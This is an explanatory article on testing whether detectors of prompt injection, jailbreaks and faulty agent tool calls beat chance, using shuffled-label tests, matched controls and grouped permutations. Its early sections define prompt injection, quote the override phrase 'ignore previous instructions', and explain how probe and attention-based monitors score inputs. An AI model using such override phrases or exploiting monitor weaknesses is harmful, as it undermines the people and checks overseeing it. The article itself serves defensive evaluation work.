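# Testing whether an AI-security detector's skill is real: shuffled labels, shuffled attention and matched controls

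## What does it mean for a detector to perform better than chance?

An AI-security detector is a classifier that scores inputs to a language model, or runs of an AI agent, for signs of an attack or a failure. Most of the attacks are prompt injections or jailbreaks. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read while working for someone else. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training. Failures are the agent's own mistakes, such as calling a software tool with made-up arguments. An operator can use the score to block an input, halt the agent or send the case to a human reviewer.

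A detector performs better than chance when its scores carry information about which inputs are attacks. This can be hard to check from published figures, because some metrics are high even for a classifier that ignores its input, and a small test set can produce a good score by luck. A detector can also beat chance on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with attacks.

### What detectors read

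Some detectors read only the text and need no access to the model they protect. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta uses, called PromptGuard 2. It is a small language model of the BERT family, with 86 million parameters in its larger version, fine-tuned to recognise explicit jailbreak phrasing such as "ignore previous instructions".

An activation probe does need that access. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. These vectors are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. This is one reason Google DeepMind now runs probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready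 Probes For Gemini*. For prompt injection, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, fitted a logistic regression to the activation vector of the last token in each piece of external data. They trained on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injected instruction. To choose a layer, they held out a fifth of the data and kept the layer that classified it best.

Other detectors use attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. For a text of n tokens, one head's weights form an n × n attention matrix. Row i holds the weights assigned for token i, which sum to 1. Column j holds the weights that token j receives from itself and later tokens. The sum of column j, called the token's attention degree, can vary, and it is high when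 many later tokens give weight to token j. Early tokens tend to have higher degrees because more tokens come after them.

Hung, Ko and colleagues built a detector on one row of this matrix, the last. In *Attention Tracker* (2024) they describe a "distraction effect": under a prompt injection, certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score as the public code computes it. Let A(I) be the attention that the final token pays to the user's instruction and A(D) the attention it pays to the external data. The head's focus score is

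FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D)),

and the detector averages it over a selected set of heads. A low average counts as a sign of attack. Although its developers call the method training-free, it selects those heads with labelled examples: a head qualifies if its mean focus score on benign inputs exceeds its mean on attacks by a wide margin, by default four standard deviations of each class added together.

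### From a score to a result

A score becomes a verdict once someone sets a threshold and flags everything beyond it. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of attacks among all inputs. Writing π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

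precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Precision therefore changes with the mix of inputs even when the detector stays the same. Zou and colleagues report that PIShield has an average false positive rate of 0.5% and an average recall of 98.6%. At those rates, precision is 99.5% when attacks and benign inputs are equally common, but about 16% when one input in a thousand is an attack.

Recall means little without the false positive rate beside it. In the same comparison, the PIShield team ran Attention Tracker on two sets of long documents and found that it caught every attack in both. It also flagged 99% of the clean documents in one set and 98% in the other. DataSentinel, a detector based on a fine-tuned language model, flagged everything, clean or attacked. (These are a competitor's measurements at one threshold each, and another threshold might have separated the documents better.)

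AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the detector tends to rank negatives above positives.

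The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't show where on the curve a detector makes its errors. On Meta's private English jailbreak benchmark, the first PromptGuard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger PromptGuard 2 model had 0.98. But when thresholds were set so that only 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one caught 97.5%.

The figure also depends on what counts as a positive. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated injections that a model obeyed from those it ignored, and compared both groups with the same 1,000 benign prompts. On a Qwen model, their adaptation of Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.949 for the obeyed injections and 0.691 for the ignored ones. Their adaptation of PIShield had 0.637 for the obeyed injections and 0.898 for the ignored ones. Which of the two is better here depends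 on whether the target is the presence of an injection or its success.

All of these numbers should come from a test set, a group of examples not used to build the detector. Developers fit the detector on a training set and often use a third group, the validation set, to choose a layer or a threshold. Kramár and colleagues use different prompts in each set and also draw validation and test prompts from different distributions, so that they don't tune a threshold on the kind of data they later test it on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how much the choice of test data matters. He trained a probe on 18 pooled datasets of malicious and benign prompts. In cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.996 when test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, but it fell to 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or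 entirely benign, so the probe could classify many prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from.

### Chance levels

If a detector's verdicts are independent of the labels and it flags a share q of all inputs, it flags a share q of the attacks and a share q of the benign inputs, so r = f = q. The formula above then gives a precision of π for any q. The other chance levels follow in the same way.

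| Metric | What it measures | Value for an uninformative detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks flagged | The share of all inputs it flags |
| False positive rate | Share of benign inputs flagged | The share of all inputs it flags |
| Precision | Share of flags that are attacks | The base rate π |
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | Up to π or 1 − π, whichever is larger |
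| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Up to 2π / (1 + π), reached by flagging everything |
| Average precision | Precision averaged over thresholds as recall rises | The base rate π |
| AUROC | Probability of ranking a positive above a negative | 0.5 |

Accuracy is most misleading when one class dominates. Kawasaki and Lee used a version of the InjecAgent benchmark with 992 attacks and 16 benign cases. A program that always answers "attack" would be right 98.4% of the time, and random scores would have an average precision of about 0.98. They measured performance with AUROC, which avoids both problems.

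*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) confirmed these chance levels by simulating 100 runs of random predictions at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed centred on 0.5 throughout. The area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, rose roughly in line with the share of positives. On an image benchmark with 90% anomalies, random guessing can therefore produce an area of 0.90.

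A fixed chance level does not make AUROC the better metric for every purpose. When attacks are rare, AUROC can be very high even though most alarms are false. A simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general rule, which many researchers draw from such cases, that average precision is preferable whenever classes are unbalanced. They object partly because average precision can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are already common. Either metric can show whether a detector beats chance, provided the base rate is reported alongside the average precision.

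Chance is also a range of scores. In simulations by Hermary and colleagues, random runs that scored above 0.5 AUROC exceeded it by as much as 0.25 on average at the worst class ratios, so a lucky run of a useless detector could score about 0.75. A single positive example would produce this average, because its rank among the negatives would be random. The AUROC would then be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the runs above 0.5 would average 0.75.

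Some real test sets are small enough for chance to move a detector's AUROC well away from 0.5. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker with five language models. Its AUROC averaged 0.97 on a dataset of short, single-turn injections. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in which the injections sit inside long tool outputs, it averaged 0.57, with individual models between 0.39 and 0.83. They had only 51 AgentDojo samples. If about half of those were attacks, the AUROC of an uninformative detector would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a score between roughly 0.34 and 0.66 could easily arise by chance. Four of the five models scored within that range, but Gemma scored 0.83, so the data don't show that the method is useless on AgentDojo.

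### A recall of 98.2%, worked through

In February 2026 Valentin Noël published a detector of hallucinated tool calls by AI agents. It counts as positives the calls that the model got wrong with no attacker involved. The detector treats an attention matrix as a network in which tokens are the nodes and attention weights are the links, and computes four summary measures in each layer. One of them, smoothness, is high when tokens that attend strongly to each other also have similar activations. The method needs no training beyond setting a threshold, which Noël calibrated on 50 to 100 labelled calls.

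The main test used 1,000 tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B, of which 217 were faulty. A single feature, smoothness in layer 26, caught 213 of the faulty calls, a recall of 98.2%. Noël describes such features as near-perfect detectors, but the precision of this one was 23.6%.

If 213 correct flags make up 23.6% of all flags, the detector flagged about 213 / 0.236 ≈ 902 of the 1,000 calls. About 689 of the flagged calls were valid, which is 88% of the 783 valid calls. Flagging 902 calls at random would catch 90.2% of the faults on average.

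| | Flagged by the feature | Left alone by the feature | Expected flags from a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 faulty calls | 213 | 4 | 196 |
| 783 valid calls | about 689 | about 94 | 706 |

The feature caught about 17 more faults than random flagging at the same rate would have. Its precision was 1.9 percentage points above the base rate of 21.7%. Its accuracy was about 31%, while a detector that never flags anything would have scored 78%. An operator who cares much more about missed faults than about false alarms could reasonably accept the lower accuracy.

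The feature's signal is probably real but small at this threshold, and the 98.2% comes mostly from flagging nine calls in ten. Only 4 of the 98 calls it left unflagged were faulty, whereas flagging the same number of calls at random would have left about 21. The feature therefore caught about 17 more faulty calls than expected by chance. The standard deviation of the random catch is about 4, so this surplus is too large to be sampling noise if the feature and threshold were fixed beforehand. However, four measures in each of 32 layers gave 128 features to choose from, and picking the best one inflates the result.

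For a detector with a single yes-or-no threshold, the area under the curve (AUROC) is (1 + r − f) / 2, which is about 0.55 for these verdicts. Noël's single-feature results also include an AUROC of 0.541, but that value appears to belong to a different feature, the entropy of layer 3 in Mistral 7B. That feature performed similarly, catching 196 of 207 faults at a precision of 22.0%, against a base rate of 20.7%. Smoothness can rank Llama's calls much better than the layer-26 verdicts suggest, with an AUROC of 0.761 in its best layer.

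Noël makes the same argument against a rival method. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, caught 99% to 100% of the faulty calls by a small Qwen model. Noël rightly dismisses this recall as illusory, because the precision equalled the base rate. Perplexity's AUROC was about 0.27, so it ranked the calls backwards, and reversing the sign would have given 0.73. But reversing the sign after seeing the test labels uses those labels, so claiming the improvement requires fresh data.

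Combinations of several features perform much better. Five features together caught 97.7% of Llama's faults at a precision of 34.0%, with an AUROC of 0.789. By the same arithmetic, this detector flagged about 62% of all calls and 53% of the valid ones, so random flagging at the same rate would have caught about 62% of the faults. On 1,000 calls by Mistral 7B, another set of five features reached an AUROC of 0.900, with a recall of 82.1% and a precision of 60.5%, which corresponds to flagging about 14% of the valid calls. On financial tool calls by Llama, where 61.3% were faulty, a set of three features had a recall of 86.1% and a precision of 81.0%, while flagging about a third of the valid calls. Random flagging could not plausibly produce any of these results, but the metrics don't show why the detectors perform better than chance.

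### Four explanations of a high score

A detector that beats chance on a benchmark may have skill, meaning that it responds to the attack or failure itself. The score may also come from leakage, where splitting or processing the data gave the detector information about the test labels. Rerunning the evaluation with shuffled labels can expose this. Another possible source is selection, which means picking the best feature, layer or threshold out of many. A shuffled-label test measures that effect if it repeats the whole search on each shuffle. The detector may also rely on a shortcut such as text length. Testing for this requires matched controls, which are benign examples that share the attack's incidental properties. Shuffling the attention weights tests more narrowly whether the signal depends on the attention pattern, and replacing the trained model with a random one tests whether it depends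 on anything the model learned.

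## How is a shuffled-label test run, and what does it rule out?

A shuffled-label test compares a detector's real score with the scores the same evaluation gives when the labels are shuffled at random. The shuffled-label scores form the null, the range of results to expect if nothing in the inputs could predict the labels. A real score above nearly all of them is hard to explain by chance. Computational biologists already used the test widely when Ojala and Garriga examined it as a general tool for assessing classifiers in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010).

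### The procedure

Suppose a team builds a probe and chooses its layer much as PIShield's developers did, then measures the probe's AUROC on a test set. A shuffled-label test of that probe has five steps.

1. Compute the real statistic, here the AUROC with the true labels.
2. Randomly permute the labels. Every input keeps its text and its activations, and the numbers of attacks and benign inputs stay the same, but an input may now carry another input's label.
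3. Rerun the whole pipeline on the permuted labels: choose the layer again, tune again, fit again, and score the test set against its permuted labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled results, with a fresh permutation each time.
5. Count the shuffled results that are at least as large as the real one. Call this number b, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

The activations don't depend on the labels, so the team can run the language model once, store the activations and retrain only the probe for each shuffle. Testing a fine-tuned text classifier such as PromptGuard 2 this way takes far more compute, because each shuffle requires another round of fine-tuning.

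The null is a fair comparison only if step 3 is run in full, so that the shuffled runs have the same opportunities to find a pattern as the real one. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease*, a study of dementia diagnosis from brain recordings, repeated feature selection, tuning and cross-validation in each of 1,000 shuffles.

If a pipeline tries several versions and keeps the best, each shuffle must repeat that search. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tried ten sizes of feature set. In each of 10,000 shuffles of the training labels, it tried all ten again and kept the highest accuracy, then compared the real accuracies with these maxima. Noël's tool-call detector would need the same correction, because the layer-26 feature was one of 128 candidates. Each shuffle would have to search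 all 128 and keep the best.

### Why the formula adds 1

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the real one if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. In that case, the true labelling is one more random arrangement. With m shuffled results and one real result, the real one is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it ranks first with probability 1/(m + 1). The formula gives this value when b is 0.

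With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p is therefore 1/1,000, however good the detector is. A claim of p = 0.0001 needs at least 9,999 shuffles, while 19 are enough to reach 0.05. Adding 1 counts the true labelling as one of the permutations, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows in its proof of the formula.

Many researchers leave out the 1 and report b/m, which looks like the natural estimate of a probability. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this makes false positives too common. If a researcher rejects whenever b/m is at most α, the true false positive rate is

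(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1),

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05 the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, so for a single test the error soon becomes small.

The problem remains serious when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 permutations. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a zero. Similarly, if an analyst tested 1,024 attention heads with 1,000 shuffles each and all the heads were useless, about one would still get p = 0.

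The added 1 pools the real result with the shuffled ones because a p-value is calculated as if the null hypothesis held, and in that case they all come from the same distribution. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) attributes an objection to the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso, who argue that if the detector does have skill, its real result comes from a different distribution and should not be pooled. They are right that the distributions would differ, but this doesn't affect a calculation that assumes the null hypothesis. The effect of the added 1 is also small, since it raises p by at most 1/(m + 1). Brainder likewise judges the formula the most adequate one for practical work.

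A small dataset also limits how low p can go. Five attacks and five benign inputs can be labelled in only 252 ways, so a valid p cannot be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004, however many shuffles are run. Random shuffles will also repeat some labellings, which makes the formula's p slightly too high. For groups of this size, Phipson and Smyth calculate that if none of 100 random shuffles reaches the real result, the exact p is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

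The test depends on drawing from the full set of allowed permutations. Some researchers have used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each class into the other, presumably because these seem to mix the labels most thoroughly. Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, warn that this tends to produce far too many false positives. A balanced permutation never resembles the true labelling, so the null distribution lacks the high scores that a chance resemblance would produce. Discarding shuffles that look too much like the original causes the same problem.

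### The hypothesis that a small p-value rejects

A small p-value is evidence against one hypothesis, that the features and the labels are independent. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, state the null in these terms. (The calculation also takes for granted that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution if the null were true.)

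The test checks the hypothesis that labels are independent of inputs, and any difference between the attacks and the benign inputs makes that hypothesis false. If the attacks in a benchmark are longer, a detector that measures only length will pass. Shuffling breaks the link between length and label, so the shuffled scores fall to about 0.5 while the real score stays high. Fomin's probe, which could classify many prompts by recognising the dataset they came from, would also pass easily if the labels were shuffled between individual prompts.

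Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, retrain medical classifiers on permuted labels and treat similar accuracy on real and permuted labels as a sign of overfitting, shortcut learning or leakage. They permute labels by group, for example giving all images of one bacterial sample the same new label, so a model that recognises the sample can still predict its label after the shuffle. The test does not catch a model that relies on a property such as length, which differs between the classes themselves.

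A detector can also have a small p-value and still perform poorly. Arias and colleagues ran 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 65 datasets, and compared the p-value of each with its F-score. In 182 experiments, the p-value was at most 0.045 but the F-score was below 0.5. In only 13, the F-score was at least 0.9 but the p-value was above 0.2. Noël's layer-26 feature is an example of the first mismatch. Most of its alarms are false, but it does slightly better than random flagging, so 999 shuffles with the feature and threshold held fixed would almost certainly give the lowest possible p-value, 0.001.

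### Shuffling before training or only at test time

A version of the test that takes less compute trains the detector once, on the true labels, and then shuffles only the test set's labels. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compared it with the full version, which pools all the data, permutes the labels and trains a new classifier each time. Test-time shuffling shows whether one trained classifier differs from chance, while retraining shows whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. They preferred retraining because they thought the permutation should cover the whole calculation of the statistic, including training, but they had no formal analysis to support this and called the difference subtle.

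The published version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that two kinds of permutation procedure keep the false positive rate at the chosen level in samples of any size. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) describes a similar choice between a "full" and a "half" permutation. Both are valid, and the half version needs less computation because it reuses part of the calculation.

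Test-time shuffling is a sound way to check a finished detector if the test labels have been used only for the final score. It is also the only option for a commercial detector that the evaluator cannot retrain. It can avoid a lot of retraining. *Diagnostic prediction of complex diseases using phase-only correlation* split its data at random 1,000 times and shuffled the test labels 50 times per split, which gave 50,000 shuffled results without 50,000 rounds of training.

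The two versions give different results when the test labels have already influenced the detector. Suppose an analyst has 50 attacks, 50 benign inputs and 1,000 attention heads whose scores are noise. She computes the AUROC of every head on all 100 inputs and reports the highest. If the heads vary independently, the highest AUROC will average about 0.69 by chance.

If she now fixed that head and shuffled the labels, the shuffled scores would centre on 0.5, fewer than one in a thousand would reach 0.69, and the useless head would look highly significant. If she instead repeated the search through all 1,000 heads in each shuffle, the best head would also score about 0.69 on the shuffled labels, and the real result would look ordinary. Attention Tracker selects its heads with labelled examples, so a full test of it would have to repeat that selection in every shuffle.

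Retraining can even correct for an inflated statistic, such as accuracy on the training data, because the shuffled runs are inflated too. But the comparison may be uninformative. An activation vector can have thousands of dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples a linear probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly. The real and shuffled accuracies would then all be 100%, b would equal m, and p would be 1 even for a probe with real skill. Ramdas and colleagues conjectured that training accuracy is a worse test statistic than held-out accuracy.

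### Shuffling each feature within a class

Ojala and Garriga proposed a further test that keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the features within each class. The tester shuffles each feature's values among the attacks, using a new shuffle for each feature, then does the same for the benign inputs. This preserves each feature's distribution within each class, and therefore its individual relationship with the label, but destroys the dependence between features within a class. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent once the class is known, and the p-value is calculated with the same formula.

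A detector might read two attention heads that are both high or both low in attacks, while in benign inputs one is high and the other low. Each head is high half the time in either class, so neither can distinguish the classes alone, but together they separate them perfectly. After a within-class shuffle, all four combinations are equally common in both classes, and the detector's performance falls to chance. Its p-value is small because its original performance came entirely from how the heads combine.

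A large p-value in this test means that the detector does no better on the real data than on data whose features have lost their dependence, so a simpler method that treats each feature separately might do as well. This doesn't count against the detector, and it doesn't show that the features are independent. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other, normally distributed and one standard deviation higher in attacks. Together they give an AUROC of 0.76, the same as one of them alone. Shuffling them within each class removes their dependence, and a detector that adds them up then reaches 0.84. The shuffled scores beat the real one and p is close to 1, even though the original features are identical. Neighbouring layers of a language model often carry much the same information, so this could easily happen with probes.

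The within-class shuffle can't replace the label shuffle as a check on luck or leakage, because it preserves each feature's own link to the label, and the shuffled scores often stay far above 0.5. It can instead help explain a result that has already passed that check. For instance, Noël's five-feature detector ranked Llama's tool calls only slightly better than the best single feature did. A within-class shuffle could show whether the detector uses the way its features vary together.

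### How far shuffled scores stray from 0.5

For AUROC there is a formula for the width of the null, which gives a quick check on any shuffled result. Let n1 be the number of positives, n0 the number of negatives and N their total. Rank all N scores from lowest to highest. If the labels are random, the positives' ranks are a random draw of n1 numbers from 1 to N. A single rank has variance (N² − 1)/12, and the sum of n1 ranks drawn without replacement has variance

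n1 × (N² − 1)/12 × n0/(N − 1) = n1 n0 (N + 1)/12.

AUROC equals this rank sum, minus a constant, divided by the number of positive-negative pairs, n1 n0. Its standard deviation is therefore

sqrt((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12 n1 n0)).

The table applies the formula to two round-numbered test sets and two from the previous section. The last two columns use a normal approximation.

| Test set | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of chance scores | Probability of 0.56 or more |
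|---|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks, 50 benign | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 15% |
| 992 attacks, 16 benign (InjecAgent) | 0.073 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 20% |
| 217 faulty, 783 valid (Llama's tool calls) | 0.022 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 attacks, 1,000 benign | 0.013 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.0002% |

The spread of chance scores depends largely on the size of the smaller class. The InjecAgent set is ten times as large as the set with 50 examples in each class, but its chance scores are more spread out because every comparison involves one of only 16 benign cases.

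A detector with real skill can still fail the test when the sample is small. With 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to reach p = 0.05, so one whose true AUROC is 0.60 would fail roughly half the time. Accuracy can be even less sensitive than AUROC. For one standard linear classifier on normally distributed data with balanced classes, Kim and colleagues found that a test based on held-out accuracy has an efficiency of about 0.56 relative to the best possible test, which means it needs roughly 1.8 times as much data to be equally likely to find a real difference.

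The formula holds for fixed scores on independent items without ties. Ties narrow the spread, and a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts produces many of them. Similar items, such as twenty attacks written from one template, can make the real uncertainty much larger than the formula gives. The formula also fails if the detector was trained on the items it is scoring. In cross-validation the folds share training data, so it is safer to take the spread from the shuffled runs.

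Researchers sometimes report a single shuffled run as a sanity check. If that run gives an AUROC of 0.56 with 50 attacks and 50 benign inputs, the result is about one standard deviation above 0.5. A pipeline with independent items and no label leakage would score that high or higher 15% of the time. With 1,000 of each, the same AUROC is 4.6 standard deviations above 0.5, which should happen about twice in a million runs. In that case, either the items are not independent or information about the labels is reaching the scores, and the team should find out which before trusting the result on the true labels.

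A single shuffled run that scores near 0.5 does not rule out a leak. If a leak raised the average shuffled score to 0.56 on the small test set, about 15% of single runs would still score 0.5 or below. The mean of 20 shuffled runs has a standard deviation of only 0.013, so a mean of 0.56 would be as strong a sign of a leak as the single run on the large set. A single run can still expose a gross error, such as a shuffled AUROC of 0.9 on a large test set. But it cannot establish that the real score is significant, because with only one shuffle (m = 1) the lowest possible p-value is 0.5.

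## Which examples may swap labels in a shuffle?

The shuffles described so far move labels freely between individual inputs. This is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every arrangement the shuffle can produce is as probable as the true one. Exchangeable labels can still depend on each other. If a team picks 50 of 100 unrelated documents at random to receive an injection, each pick changes the odds for the rest, but every set of 50 is equally likely, so the labels may swap freely.

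Exchangeability fails when examples come in groups. A developer may reword one document ten times, fill one jailbreak template with a hundred requests, or count every turn of a conversation as a row. Rows in a group usually share a label, but a row-by-row shuffle tends to give them different ones. If half of all labels are "attack", ten variants of one document keep a common label in only about one shuffle in 500. Almost every shuffled dataset is then one that the collection process could not have produced. The opposite problem arises when a dataset holds an attack version and a benign version of each request. The two versions always have different labels in the real data, but a row-by-row shuffle gives them the same label about half the time.

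### A leak that a row-level shuffle misses

Suppose 100 documents get their labels by coin flip, and each has ten near-identical variants that share its label. An analyst randomly puts 80% of the 1,000 rows in the training set and the rest in the test set. Her detector is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test row the label of the most similar training row. Because the labels are random, no detector could predict a new document's label better than chance.

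| Labels | Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rows at random | About 100% |
| Shuffled row by row | Rows at random | About 50% |
| Shuffled document by document | Rows at random | About 100% |
| Original | Whole documents | About 50% |

The classifier scores about 100% on the original labels because it matches test rows to training rows from the same document. Each test row has nine siblings, and the chance that all nine also landed in the test set is less than one in a million, so the nearest training row is almost always a sibling with the same label.

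After a row-level shuffle, siblings carry unrelated labels, so copying a sibling's label no longer helps the classifier. The analyst sees shuffled scores of about 50% and a real score near 100%. With 999 shuffles, she gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, and the classifier appears to pass. The p-value is correct for the hypothesis it tests, since rows and labels are dependent. But the shuffle removed the leak along with any genuine signal, so shuffled scores near chance don't rule out leakage through duplicates.

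A document-level shuffle gives all ten variants of a document the same new label. This breaks any link between a document's content and its label, but its variants still share a label, so the classifier still scores about 100%. The p-value is close to 1, and the high score on shuffled labels shows that there is a leak.

Splitting by document removes the leak, but a row-level shuffle is still invalid because the 200 test rows come from only 20 documents. If the classifier gives all variants of a document the same verdict, its accuracy varies like 20 coin flips, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Shuffling by document reproduces that spread, while shuffling by row gives a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. A useless classifier of this kind gets at least 12 of the 20 documents right 25% of the time, and all of those results would be significant in a row-level test at the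 0.05 level.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated the same problem with families. Free shuffling kept the false positive rate at 5% unless relatives resembled each other in both the outcome and the explanatory variable, in which case the rate was too high. Variants of one document have the same problem, because they share a label and have similar activations. The team also looked for links between body size and brain structure in about 500 people, many of them siblings. Free shuffling found a few small brain regions that seemed significant, but none were significant under a shuffle that respected family structure.

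### The disease-and-participant study

Medical researchers had found this leak when trying to diagnose disease from phone recordings. Each participant contributes many records, so a classifier trained on a person's voice can recognise it in the test set and output the diagnosis it learned for that person. Saeb and colleagues had warned of this in 2017, and found that 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements split their data by record. Little and colleagues replied that the model may underfit when the data is split by participant and the participants are few and dissimilar, so a lower score doesn't prove that the higher one was false.

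*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) presents a permutation test to separate these explanations. The test shuffles the diagnoses between participants, so that all of one person's records get the same new label. It then applies the original record-level split, trains a new classifier and computes its AUROC. Shuffling breaks the link between the features and the disease, but the features still identify people. Repeating the shuffle gives a null distribution whose centre shows how well the classifier can do by recognising people. The rank of the real score within that distribution shows whether the classifier has also learned something about the disease.

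The data came from mPower, an iPhone study of Parkinson's disease. The sample was 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age and, where several matches were possible, by education. Each had provided at least 100 records over six months. A random forest trained on 13 voice features had an AUROC of 0.952 when the records were split at random, half for training and half for testing. When diagnoses were shuffled among participants 10,000 times, the median AUROC was 0.954 (p = 0.58), so the classifier predicted random diagnoses about as well as real ones. None of 30 further random splits gave a p-value below 0.05. When each participant's records were kept in a single set, the classifier did no better than chance (p = 0.72).

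In a second task, tapping on the screen, the null was again well above 0.5, but the real score was even higher, with p = 0.014 for the split by record and 0.055 for the split by participant. The group-level shuffle can therefore detect real skill even when there is also a leak.

Little and colleagues were partly right about underfitting. Chaibub Neto's team accepts that it contributed to the large variation between splits in the participant-level tapping results. When the team raised the number of participants to 290, with fewer records from each, the p-values fell considerably. But underfitting cannot explain why the null distribution for the voice data was centred on an AUROC of 0.954, because the shuffled labels contain no information about disease. With 240 participants, the voice AUROC fell, presumably because more people are harder to tell apart, and no split gave a p-value below 0.05.

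A group-level null can be slightly above 0.5 even when there are no individual traits to recognise. In one of the team's simulations, 20 participants differed only in disease status, and the null still had a median of 0.55. This is probably because, with so few participants, shuffled labels often overlap by chance with the true labels or their reverse. The classifier can learn that overlap and use it on the same people in the test set. A detector with real skill could shift a group-level null in the same way if the split is by row.

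To test whether such a shift is larger than chance would produce, Chaibub Neto and colleagues also shuffle the feature rows among all records, which breaks their link to identity. They compare the original median with medians from 1,000 such shuffles, each based on 300 label shuffles, so the test takes 300,000 rounds of training. A quicker check compares the median with the normal approximation for AUROC given in the previous section. A small p-value from this check is convincing evidence of a shift, but a large one doesn't rule a shift out, because the check missed the shift to 0.55 that the full test detected.

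The journal version, *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), adds two public voice datasets, and the nulls were above 0.5 in both. It recommends avoiding record-level splits in diagnostic work altogether. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* uses the same block shuffle on movement data, after a more direct check in which classifiers trained to identify the child behind each record were right every time. A security team could likewise train a classifier to identify the template or source document behind each row. A high score would show that the features make such a leak possible, but not that the detector uses it.

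### Groups with mixed labels

The participant-level shuffle requires every member of a group to have the same label. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes two restricted shuffles without this requirement. A whole-block shuffle exchanges complete groups and keeps the order inside each one. A within-block shuffle exchanges members only within their own group.

Whole-block and within-block shuffles could both apply to the data in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of classifiers that judge whether a model's answer is harmful. Sixteen models answer each adversarial question, and one question can have both harmful and safe answers. The developers keep all answers to a question on the same side of the split, because a classifier could otherwise learn which questions tend to draw harmful answers. A whole-block shuffle would move a question's full set of labels to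 another question, keeping each label with the same model. A within-block shuffle would permute the labels among the answers to one question. This preserves each question's share of harmful answers, so it tests whether the classifier learns anything from the answer that it couldn't learn from the question.

In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) permute labels within batches to check statistical software. They train a classifier to distinguish the software's samples from correct ones. Each simulation yields a batch of both kinds based on the same data, and the whole batch goes into either training or validation. After training the classifier once, they permute the validation labels within each batch. They prove that the test is valid for any classifier and any number of simulations, although their p-value formula omits the added 1. In a security dataset, a batch could be the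 attack and benign versions of one request.

The same restriction can hold a known confounder fixed. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* permutes its targets only among people scanned at the same site, or only among people of the same gender. Shuffling within sites preserves the association between site and target, so a model that predicts from the site alone does as well on the shuffled data as on the real data. For Fomin's probe, the equivalent shuffle would swap labels only within each of the 18 source datasets. Datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign would keep all their labels, so the shuffled scores would remain high. The p-value would be small only if the probe also separated attacks from benign prompts inside the mixed datasets.

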